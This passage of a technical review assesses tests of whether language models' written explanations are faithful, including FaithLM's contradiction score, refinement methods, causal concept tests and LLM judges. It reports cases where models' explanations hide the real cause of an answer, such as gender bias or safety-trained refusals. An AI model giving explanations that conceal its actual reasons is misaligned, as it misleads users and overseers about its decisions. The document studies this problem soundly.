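The other procedure improves the prompt that asks for explanations rather than the individual explanations. At each step, the program draws a sample of training questions, and the explainer uses the current prompt to explain the target model's answer to each one. The prompt's score is the average contradiction score of those explanations. The program adds the prompt and its score to a list of earlier prompts and their scores, and the explainer proposes a new prompt.

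This list is informative because averages can take many values. In a sample list, a plain request for objective explanations scores 0.21, while a request for a concise explanation of "only the key reasoning or assumptions" behind the response scores 0.53.

The averages are noisy, though. Chuang and colleagues give the sample as 15 questions in one place and 30 in another, and the number of steps as 50 or 100. An average near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09 with 30 questions and 0.13 with 15, so small differences between prompts can't be distinguished from noise. Accordingly, the optimisation curves rise overall but dip many times.

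The winning prompts mostly ask for short, impartial explanations that stick to the main reasoning. One of them, which Claude 2 wrote for commonsense questions, also includes Claude's remarks on its own work, beginning "I tried distilling this down to". A person writing the prompt by hand would leave these remarks out, but the search selects prompts only by score.

The optimised prompts also worked on datasets that the search had not used. Chuang and colleagues tried the prompt optimised on ECQA, the commonsense questions that the coins example came from, on Social IQA, another set of commonsense questions. They also tried a prompt optimised on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, on the similar XCOPA. Claude 2 explained the answers of Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. In both cases, the transferred prompt got higher contradiction scores than the human-written one without further optimisation.

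### What FaithLM gained

The main experiments used three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | Commonsense questions with five options | 500 |
| TriviaQA-Long | Trivia questions with long evidence documents | 300 |
| COPA | Choosing the likelier of two causes or effects | 500 |

The target models were Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, and the explainers were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Each explainer also wrote the statements contradicting its explanations. Scores are averaged over three runs. All four models came out in 2023 or earlier, so these results concern models far weaker than current ones. The abstract of the EACL version mentions "multiple LLM backbones" but doesn't name them.

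One baseline was a self-explanation in the style of Madsen and colleagues, and the other used the model's chain of thought as the explanation.

After 20 steps, FaithLM had clearly higher contradiction scores than both baselines on all three datasets, and the curves had levelled off by then. Its explanations were also closer to human-written ones, according to the language models that compared them. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the scores were:

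| Explanation | Contradiction score |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.4715 |
| Self-explanation | 0.6956 |
| FaithLM | 0.9565 |

If we take these figures at face value, contradicting the explanation changed the answer about 70% of the time for self-explanations and about 96% of the time for optimised ones. Optimisation therefore removed about six-sevenths of the cases in which the answer stayed the same.

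### Twenty tries against one

I don't think we can take these figures at face value, because FaithLM had up to 20 attempts at each question and the baselines had one.

Suppose that each draft has an independent chance $p$ of producing a flip, and that later drafts are no better than the first. The chance of at least one flip in $n$ drafts is $1-(1-p)^n$, the formula that applied earlier to repeated counterfactual edits:

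| Chance of a flip per draft | 1 draft | 5 drafts | 20 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | more than 99% |

With a 10% chance per draft, 20 drafts would raise the reported score from 0.10 to 0.88 without any improvement in the explanations.

The problem looks worse on MedMCQA, where a self-explanation already passed with probability 0.6956. Three independent attempts at that rate would give at least one flip $1 - 0.3044^3 = 97\%$ of the time, slightly more than FaithLM achieved with up to 20 attempts.

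Real attempts aren't independent. If a target model is certain of its answer, every contradiction may fail to change it, and then 20 drafts do no better than one. The calculation therefore shows only that repetition could have produced a gain the size of FaithLM's. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

Some of the flips may not have depended on the explanation. In the main experiments, the target models ran at a *temperature* (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words) of 0.7, or 0.5 on TriviaQA-Long. At these settings, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, and the loop would count such a change as a success and stop. The size of this effect is easy to measure by asking each question 20 times with no hint and counting the questions whose answer changes at least once.

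### Would the winning explanations pass again?

A retest would settle most of this. For each final explanation, the evaluator agent would write a new contradicting statement, and the target model would answer once more. Chuang and colleagues report no such retest in the 2024 version.

A retest of the winning drafts could show how much of the search's gain is luck. If every draft has the same 10% chance of flipping the answer, a search over 20 drafts would find a flip for 88% of questions, but only 10% of the winning drafts would flip the answer again on a retest, so the whole gain would be luck. Now suppose nine in ten drafts have a 5% chance of a flip and the rest have a 60% chance. A single draft would then flip the answer 10.5% of the time, and a search over 20 drafts would find a flip for 89% of questions. But 43% of the winning drafts would be ones with only a 5% chance, and on a retest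 only 36% of the winners would flip the answer again. The search would have found better explanations, since 36% is well above 10.5%, but most of the reported gain would still disappear.

For a fair comparison with FaithLM, the baselines should also change to 20 self-explanations per question, with the same rule of keeping the first that passes. If FaithLM still did better, the gain would be attributable to its list of earlier drafts and scores.

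A random baseline would also help. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue that benchmarks which make a single intervention and run no statistical test can't distinguish faithfulness from chance. Their framework compares each explanation with matched random ones under several kinds of intervention. For FaithLM, this would mean contradicting 20 random statements of similar length and measuring how often the answer flips.

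### Is it wrong to report the score that you optimised?

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that every metric for explanations comes with a search procedure for finding the explanation that scores best. If we believe that a metric captures what makes an explanation good, we should use the result of that search instead of inventing a method on other grounds and hoping that it scores well. The paper does this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two word-deletion measures, using a beam search, which builds up a solution while keeping several of the best partial ones at each stage. The resulting explanations did as well as or better than those from LIME and other existing methods across a set of evaluations.

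I find this convincing for word deletion. Once we fix the words to delete, a classifier that returns probabilities gives the same result every time, so the score is a stable property of the explanation. FaithLM's score, however, depends on one sampled contradiction and one sampled answer. A search over such a noisy score finds explanations that scored well by chance as well as good ones, and more of these lucky ones as it tries more drafts. Averaging each draft's score over ten contradictions, for example, would reduce the problem but take ten times the computation.

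### Who wrote the baseline explanations?

Chuang and colleagues don't say which model wrote the baseline explanations when Claude 2 explained Vicuna-7B's answers, and either possibility is a problem.

If Vicuna-7B explained its own answers, the baseline was a true self-explanation, but FaithLM differed from it by using both a search and a much more capable writer, Claude 2. Claude 2 may write clearer sentences, which are easier to contradict. If Claude 2 wrote the baselines, the writer was the same, but the baselines were not self-explanations because Claude 2 was explaining another model's answers. The comparison would then measure the value of searching but not the gain over self-explanation.

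The explainer's first draft would be a better control, because the explainer also writes the final explanation but produces the first draft from the original prompt, before seeing any earlier drafts or scores. FaithLM's optimisation curves come close to this comparison by showing how scores rise over the optimisation steps, but they don't remove the advantage of repeated tries.

I think the prompt experiments are the best evidence for FaithLM. The second loop tuned its prompts on training questions, and Chuang and colleagues then evaluated them on test questions, where a prompt that had only been lucky in training would have had no advantage. The optimised prompts beat the human-written prompt even when the first loop was switched off and each prompt produced only one explanation per question. The optimised prompts' transfer to Social IQA and XCOPA is further evidence. Optimisation can therefore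 raise the contradiction score by more than luck would, but these experiments don't show that the much larger gains from rewriting each explanation are also more than luck.

### Refinement with a separate test

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) reports a comparison that avoids several of these problems. The target model explains its own answer throughout, and the procedure doesn't use the result of the test later used to evaluate the explanation.

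The model answers a question and explains its answer, then receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, for up to three rounds. Wang and Atanasova tried two kinds of feedback. One is a critique that the model writes of its own explanation, and the other is a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. The list comes either from the model itself, when prompted for importance scores, or from one of two attribution methods. One method is based on the model's attention weights. The other, integrated gradients, adds up the sensitivity of the output to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real text.

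This method is a hybrid of self-explanation and optimisation. If the feedback is a critique or a list of words the model chose itself, the result is a self-explanation revised over several drafts. Feedback from an attribution method bases the revisions on measurements of the model, but the method still doesn't search for the highest-scoring explanation.

The test inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question. Suppose that "coins" becomes "shiny coins" and the model's answer changes from "purse" to "desk". The word "shiny" evidently made a difference, so an explanation of the new answer should mention it. If it doesn't, it counts as unfaithful:

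$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{explanations that omit the inserted word}}{\text{insertions that changed the answer}}$$

GPT-4o wrote 20 insertions for each of 3,000 questions, 1,000 each from ECQA, ComVE and e-SNLI. The task in ComVE is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense, and in e-SNLI it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The target models were versions of Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

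As a baseline, each model also wrote 20 explanations at random, and a program chose the one closest in meaning to the average of all 20. Here are the unfaithfulness rates after three rounds, averaged over the four models (lower is better):

| Explanation | ComVE | ECQA | e-SNLI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self-explanation | 70.7% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 samples | 66.9% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 49.7% |
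| Refined with a written critique | 61.9% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 47.6% |
| Refined with words the model chose | 51.2% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Refined with words from attention | 50.5% | 29.9% | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Refined with words from integrated gradients | 50.6% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 36.3% |

The best method lowered the rate by 18.8 percentage points from the first self-explanation and by 13.7 points from the sampled baseline. This baseline picks the most typical sample without checking it against the test, so it is a reasonable comparison for the refinement procedure, which can't check its drafts against the test either. Evaluating FaithLM would require a baseline that picks a sample that passes the test.

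Written self-criticism beat the sampled baseline by only 2.2 points overall, and for Falcon on e-SNLI it left the explanations slightly worse than the first drafts. Explanations improved much more when the models had specific words to work with. Words that the model named itself worked almost as well as words from the attribution methods, with a gap of at most 1.2 points. This agrees with Teofili and colleagues' finding on database records that models are fairly good at naming candidate words, even when they rank them badly.

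The test favours word lists because it checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. An explanation that copied out the entire question would get a perfect score. Five words are a large share of the content of a short sentence, so a model that works all five into its explanation will often include the inserted one. Longer explanations also generally had lower unfaithfulness rates, but length can't explain the whole gain, because the written critiques produced much longer explanations than the word lists did and gained far less. Part of the gain may still come from mentioning more of the question, and testing feedback made of five random words would show how large that part is.

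The test is also easy to pass, since an explanation only has to mention "shiny". A model could write that shiny coins belong on a desk even if the word played no such role in its decision. Yet the best refined explanations still failed in more than a third of cases overall and in half of those on ComVE. On ECQA, attention-based feedback halved Qwen's failure rate from 52.7% to 26.3%, but lowered Mistral's only from 47.0% to 42.0%.

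## Does a changed answer under contradiction show that an explanation was faithful?

Even a changed answer that recurs on every retest needs interpreting. *FaithLM* introduces the contradiction test with a question about magnets. A user asks whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The target model says "No", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the prompt includes the contradicting statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the model says "Yes". The paper concludes that the explanation contained information the model needed for its first answer.

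Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The explanation names a reason for the answer.
2. The contradicting statement reverses that reason and does nothing else.
3. The target model's answer changes.
4. Therefore the model was using that reason when it first answered.

The magnet example casts doubt on whether a changed answer shows that an explanation was faithful. The hint that similar poles pull each other closer implies the answer "Yes". Suppose the model had originally answered "No" only because it tends to say "No" to questions that begin with "Can". It could still infer "Yes" from the hint, and its explanation about poles would score 1 even though it had played no part in the original answer.

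The EACL version of *FaithLM* calls the score "a sound and discriminative estimator of faithfulness" based on a theoretical analysis. The score rests on the principle that contradicting a faithful explanation should change the prediction. The test needs the converse, that a changed prediction indicates a faithful explanation. If "faithful" simply means that contradicting the explanation changes the answer, the score measures faithfulness almost by definition, but this property may have nothing to do with what caused the answer. Linking the property to the cause takes at least two assumptions, both of which fail in ordinary cases. The first is that the contradicting statement affects the answer only through the reason it reverses. The second is that a model will stop using a reason it relied on when the prompt contains the opposite claim.

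### Contradicting the answer along with the reason

In another of *FaithLM*'s examples, the target model correctly answers "purse" to the question about carrying coins. The explanation is that people carry purses with them and that purses have compartments for small items. The contradicting statement begins by denying that a purse is a good place to put coins, and adds that "purses are designed for other items, not coins". This rejects the answer itself. An obedient model will now pick something else, whether it first chose "purse" because of the compartments or because "purse" was the last option. (The statement is also garbled, since it talks about someone who *doesn't* want to bring the coins.)

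Another example has a different problem, because the hint gives away the right answer. The question is what a child who wanted to test electricity felt, and the target model wrongly answers "cause fire". The explanation is that the model associated testing electricity with fire and failed to understand that contact can cause a shock. The evaluator agent's opposite explanation, given as the hint, is that the model correctly predicted there would be no fire and understood that contact causes a shock. If the target model switches to "shock", which is the right answer, we learn very little about why it said "cause fire".

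The instructions to the evaluator agent make such statements likely. The agent has to write a sentence that means the opposite of the explanation, but it isn't given the question or the options, so it has no way to avoid the answer. It also has to choose what to deny. The purse explanation makes several claims (people carry purses, purses have compartments, coins fit in them), and denying any one of them makes the whole explanation false. A changed answer doesn't show which claim mattered, so the purse explanation could pass even if only one of its three claims affected the model's original answer.

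A narrower statement, such as "Purses have no compartments for small items", doesn't rule out the answer "purse". If the model still changed its answer, that would be better evidence that compartments had mattered. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the statement may have led the model to consider compartments for the first time.

The apple-tree drafts in FaithLM's prompts seem to support the opposite conclusion. The draft that scored 0 did little more than repeat the answer, "farmland". Its natural opposite, that apple trees are rare in farmland, would deny the answer as directly as the purse statement did. The draft that scored 1 gave a specific reason, open space and fertile soil. The test should give these scores, since only the second draft offered a real reason.

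However, the two drafts are sample entries in a prompt template. The template omits the contradicting statements and the target model's new answers, and its scores may only illustrate the format for the explainer. Even if the scores are real, they are just two yes-or-no outcomes on one question. To establish the pattern, researchers would have to score many restatements and many specific reasons for the same answers and compare the averages.

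### Obedient and stubborn models

A flip is good evidence only if the same model would rarely flip for an unfaithful explanation. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $F$ means that the explanation is faithful, then

$$P(F \mid \text{flip}) = \frac{P(\text{flip} \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(\text{flip} \mid F)\,P(F) + P(\text{flip} \mid \neg F)\,P(\neg F)}$$

Here are two invented target models, on the assumption that half of all explanations are faithful:

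| | Obedient model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip if the explanation is faithful | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a flip if it is unfaithful | 80% | 2% |
| Contradiction score | 85% | 11% |
| Faithful share of the explanations that flip the answer | 53% | 91% |
| Faithful share of those that don't | 33% | 45% |

The obedient model has a much higher contradiction score, but a changed answer barely affects the odds that its explanation was faithful. For the stubborn model, a changed answer is strong evidence of faithfulness, but an unchanged answer is almost no evidence either way, because 45% of the explanations that fail to change the answer are faithful.

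A model can reasonably keep its answer when a hint is false. If it has learned that water boils at 100°C, it may treat a statement to the contrary as a mistake and still answer that water cannot boil at 10°C. The explanation then scores 0, even if the model relied on exactly that boiling point. This is more likely when the model is more confident in the fact it relied on. A model with two sufficient reasons will also keep its answer when a hint contradicts only one of them.

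These false negatives lower the score and can also misdirect FaithLM's search. If contradicting a faithful explanation doesn't change the target model's answer, the search continues until it finds a claim whose contradiction does, so it can replace the true reason with a worse one.

Reported contradiction scores correspond to the third row of the table, but interpreting them requires the second, which is how often answers change when an unfaithful explanation is contradicted. Researchers could estimate this rate by planting a cue, as Turpin's team did with the position of the right answer, then contradicting the explanation in cases where the cue changed the model's answer but the explanation gave some other reason. If the answer changes about as often as it does for ordinary explanations, the test is measuring the model's tendency to go along with the contradiction.

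### Answers that change for no good reason

Sampling can change the answer even without the contradicting statement, as the earlier discussion of repeated drafts showed. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still react to irrelevant wording. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a model judging whether one sentence follows from another. At first the model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After the word "grayish" was added to the text, it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, and its explanation didn't mention the word. If one adjective can change the answer, so can a whole extra sentence labelled as true.

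Herrewijnen and colleagues include both problems among their objections to faithfulness tests. They say that a single run should never count as definitive evidence, and that researchers should measure sensitivity to the prompt as a separate variable. They cite work in which adding "Please answer this question" made a model less accurate.

Neither objection is fatal, since repeated runs and control sentences can deal with much of the problem. For the contradiction test, the controls could be an unrelated sentence of the same length, and the explanation itself in place of its opposite. Any flips that these produce have nothing to do with contradiction. The quantity of interest is then the difference

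$$P(\text{flip} \mid \text{contradicting statement}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{control statement})$$

with each probability estimated over many runs. This removes the effect of random variation and of extra text, but not of obedience, because neither control tells the model to change its answer.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the text is edited. Basu and Chakraborty tested two attribution methods on seven language models and found that scores for the same explanations differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on the edit. Deletion usually gave higher scores than other edits on short texts and lower ones on long texts. In a third of the set-ups, the explanations did worse than random ones. An attribution that picks out "a" and "movie" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" would be an example. Basu and Chakraborty recommend comparing results across several kinds of edit instead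 of trusting one number, whereas a contradiction score comes from only one kind.

### Changing the facts in the question

Researchers can also change a detail in the question, rather than add a hint, and check whether the explanation reflects how much that detail affected the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personal traits and age, but never gender.

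The contradiction test would probably miss a reason that the explanation leaves out, because it examines only what the explanation contains. If the explanation says the chosen candidate is good at solving problems, the evaluator agent might write that the candidate is bad at solving them. GPT-3.5 might well change its answer, and the explanation would pass despite the omission.

Matton and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. The target model answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept $C$ on the answer is

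$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c' \in C'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original question, $C'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question after a change from $c$ to $c'$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the target model's answers have the same distribution before and after the change, and grows as the two distributions move apart. GPT-4o also reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two sets of numbers, so a perfect score means that the model cites concepts in proportion to their real effect.

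One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, while the rich man was checking the oven. These are the results for GPT-4o as the target model:

| Concept | Causal effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
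| The activity they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Their estimate differs because their statistical model pools information across questions. The interval is wide because the correlation is calculated from only three concepts, but the bottom row is clear without statistics.

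GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and said that the question was ambiguous. After the editing step removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was at least as ambiguous, yet GPT-4o often named the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model refuse to judge when a question mentions a sensitive attribute. If so, the explanations left out a sensible reason for refusing, not a prejudice.

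They ran the method on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and got these scores, with 90% intervals:

| Target model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The weakest model scored highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. A higher score also isn't necessarily more reassuring, because GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training, and most users would consider hiding social bias worse.

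On one medical question about a patient with anorexia, Claude's explanations never cited her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer (0.32). They cited her vital signs every time, although the effect of those was only 0.07, so a doctor reading the explanations would check the wrong evidence.

The method has its own limits. It can't detect a reason that isn't in the question, such as the boiling point of water. It has trouble with correlated concepts, because a model can infer a deleted fact from one that remains. A language model also writes the edits, and it sometimes makes mistakes. The result describes how a model tends to explain its answers to a question, not whether one particular explanation is faithful. Researchers still use the measure, but usually alongside others. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), for example,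 reports it as one of three independent metrics.

### Grading the tests on models with known reasons

A direct way to check a test of faithfulness is to apply it to explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such explanations by editing the facts that models had learned. For example, one model is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both answer "No" to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the Berlin model and unfaithful for the London model.

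A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. *Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does, with a tie counting as half:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v) \in Z} d(u,v), \qquad d(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \text{ scores higher} \\ 0.5 & \text{if they tie} \\ 0 & \text{if } v \text{ scores higher} \end{cases}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ is the faithful explanation in a pair, and $v$ is the unfaithful one. Random scores would give 0.5.

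Zaman and Srivastava graded six tests. Four alter a chain of thought and measure how much the model's probability for its answer falls. *Early answering* cuts the text short, *filler tokens* replaces it with dots, and *adding mistakes* inserts an error and lets the model continue from there. *Paraphrasing* rewords the text, and in this test a changed answer counts against the explanation. *CC-SHAP* uses SHAP to score each input word's influence on the answer and on the explanation, then checks whether the two sets of scores agree. The sixth test, *simulatability*, measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer.

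Each cell in the table below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the mean of all eight figures.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.50 |
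| *Chain of thought* | | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.65 |
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.73 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.48 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.55 |

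Most of these tests are barely better than chance. The filler tokens test is the only one that scored above 0.5 for both models on every task, and it still ranks the unfaithful explanation higher in many cases.

FaithLM's score isn't in the table. The most similar metric is adding mistakes, which averaged 0.54. It also gives the model a false statement and looks for a change, though it corrupts the model's own reasoning, while FaithLM adds a hint to the question. FaithLM's yes-or-no scoring is a further weakness. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the Qwen results by whether the answer flipped, adding mistakes fell to between 0.485 and 0.530 depending on the task, and filler tokens fell from 0.828 to 0.500 on fact-checking. Flip-based scores often tie because both explanations in a pair get 0 or both get 1.

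The same framework could grade the contradiction score, because FaithLM's test accepts explanations from outside and scores them one at a time, as the framework requires. The Paris question suggests that the outcome would depend on how the evaluator agent words the contradiction. Suppose the Berlin model receives the unfaithful explanation "London is the capital of France, not Paris". If the agent writes "Paris is the capital of France, not London", a model that follows this statement will switch to "Yes", just as it would after the opposite of the faithful explanation, so the two explanations tie. If the agent writes only "London is not the capital of France", the Berlin model should keep its answer, and the test can tell the explanations apart.

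The grades are reliable only if the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false facts in the prompt, then checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, probably because the models' knowledge of real capitals interfered. The analogy grades may therefore favour tests that score the wrong explanation higher, which could be why CC-SHAP varies from 0.318 to 0.939 there. Most of the explanations were also written to match the edits rather than generated by the models, and both models are small.

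The way a test corrupts the text also affects its results. Replacing a whole explanation with one set of dots, instead of a set for every character, raised the filler-token scores on every task except counting. Zaman and Srivastava think the models were partly reacting to text unlike their usual input.

### Are these tests of faithfulness or of self-consistency?

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who devised CC-SHAP, raise a more basic objection. Tests that edit a prompt and watch the answer only compare a model's outputs with each other. They can show that a model's explanation fits its answers to other prompts, which is self-consistency, but not that the explanation describes the computation behind the original answer. The target model in the magnet example behaves exactly as its explanation predicts, and would do so even if a habit of saying "No" had produced the original answer.

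CC-SHAP, their proposed improvement, compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation, so it can detect a mismatch even when the answer doesn't change. But it still relies on how outputs respond to changes in the input, and Zaman and Srivastava's grades for it average only about 0.55.

Another reply is to look inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts of the network affect the output. The paper's measure, Causal Faithfulness, checks whether the parts that matter for the answer also matter for the explanation. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training tended to give more faithful explanations. The measure still tests consistency, but in the model's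 internal workings rather than its text, and it rules out many of the accidental agreements that a changed-answer test allows. However, it requires access to the model's internal values, which users of commercial models don't have.

The objection also matters less to a user who only wants to know how a model will behave in other cases, and who can therefore treat reliable consistency as enough. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take roughly this view when they test whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour, regardless of whether the explanations helped cause the model's answers.

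Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry that unnatural text in edited prompts may trigger refusals or other odd behaviour, that text written by a language model may contain patterns another model recognises, and that a model may prefer its own writing. In Matton and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4o edited the questions that GPT-4o then answered. Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiments measuring how much this distorts the results. They concede that one of their objections can also count in the test's favour, because if a model ignores the input and answers from stored knowledge, an explanation that credits the input is unfaithful and should fail the test.

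*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that addresses the concern about unnatural prompts. An explanation must predict the effects of a given family of edits to within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have covered edits of that family. If a model has never seen text with gaps, deleting words from its prompt fails the second condition, however well the explanation predicts the result. It is less clear whether the contradiction test meets that condition. Chat models have probably seen many "suppose that" questions in training, but those questions teach a model to accept a premise and reason from it, and that tendency makes a changed answer hard to interpret.

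## How do evaluator agents judge explanations, and how reliable are they?

Nearly every test of a written explanation uses an evaluator agent at some point, and papers often call all of these models "judges". They do four different jobs:

| Job | What the agent sees | What it returns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a contradiction | The explanation, often without the question | A sentence with the opposite meaning | The sentence denies the answer itself, or denies a claim that didn't matter |
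| Classifying two texts | Two explanations | A label such as "similar" or "unrelated" | The labels are vague, or the second text is the wrong standard |
| Giving a score | The question, the answer and the explanation | A number | A convincing story scores as well as a true one |
| Predicting the target model | The explanation and a new question | A guess at the target model's answer | The agent guesses from its own knowledge and ignores the explanation |

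When an agent writes a contradiction or makes a prediction, researchers also run the target model, and its behaviour determines the result. A poor agent makes such a test noisier or biased, but researchers can measure some of this effect. For example, if an agent predicts just as well without the explanation, the explanation added nothing. When an agent classifies or scores, researchers don't run the target model again, so the agent's opinion is the result.

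### FaithLM's comparison with human explanations

*FaithLM* compared its optimised explanations with human ones by classification. The evaluators were GPT-3.5 and two smaller models, RoBERTa-Large and XLNet-Large, trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). Each evaluator compared an explanation of the target model's answer with the human-written explanation for the same ECQA question, and classified the pair as similar, dissimilar or unrelated. FaithLM's explanations were classified as similar more often than the self-explanations or chains of thought were. The abstract of the EACL version of *FaithLM* accordingly describes its explanations as "more aligned with human rationales".

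The prompt the paper prints for GPT-3.5 doesn't match this description. Its three classes are "relevant contents", "irrelevant contents" and "irrelevant contents" again. This may be an error in the appendix rather than in the experiment. If GPT-3.5 did receive this prompt, its choice between the last two classes was arbitrary, so its results can't show whether an explanation that didn't match the human one was off-topic or made a different argument about the same subject.

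The share in the top class is less affected, since GPT-3.5 judged every method with the same prompt. But "relevant" is a looser standard than "similar". For example, an explanation of why coins might go in a desk is clearly relevant to one of why they go in a purse. A later sentence in the prompt does tell GPT-3.5 to pay special attention to similar contents, so the standard mixes the two. The prompt also mentions a "user instruction" but has no slot for one, so GPT-3.5 was never given the question or the target model's answer.

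The mistake can't have affected the two inference models, which don't use this prompt, or FaithLM's separate check on its contradicting statements, which used a prompt with three distinct classes. The inference models have a different weakness. For example, "A purse is a small bag for money" and "Purses have compartments for coins" both support the answer "purse", but neither follows from the other, so the correct label is "neutral". FaithLM counted "neutral" as unrelated in the check on contradicting statements. If it did the same in the comparison with human explanations, it would have counted two good reasons for the same answer as unrelated.

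In a further run, GPT-3.5 rated each pair from one to five. The paper's only rating prompt is for contradicting statements, and its scale runs from one (the opposite) to five (the same). An unrelated text has no obvious place on this scale, except perhaps in the middle, where it would score higher than an explanation that disagreed with the human one.

### Matching a human explanation when the model is wrong

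Even with perfect labels, a less faithful explainer could easily score higher than a more faithful one, because the human explanations in ECQA argue for the correct answer. Suppose a target model gets 60 of 100 questions right. An explainer that ignored the target model and always argued for the correct answer could match the human explanation all 100 times. A perfectly faithful explainer could match it about 60 times at most, and fewer if the model chose some of those correct answers because of their position in the list.

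FaithLM's explanation of "desk", for example, ends by recommending a purse. That recommendation is the part closest to what a human annotator would write, but it does not help explain why the model answered "desk". Separate results for right and wrong answers would show how much of FaithLM's advantage comes from cases like this.

Herrewijnen and colleagues treat closeness to a human explanation as a measure of plausibility, and they have doubts about using it even for that. People explain the same decision differently. Two annotators deciding whether a post is hate speech may also read it differently and give different labels for different reasons, so a single reference explanation turns one valid view into the standard. Technical vocabulary may convince a layperson when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. They also cite studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive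 when the model's answer was wrong. Replacing GPT-3.5 with a human panel would therefore not be a safe way to measure faithfulness.

### What a judge can't learn from the text

An agent can be asked directly to score whether an explanation is faithful, but it can't always tell from the question, answer and explanation alone. Suppose two target models both answer "desk" and explain that desks have drawers. The first relied on drawers, while the second chose the fourth option because of its position. The judge receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different scores, even though only the first explanation is faithful.

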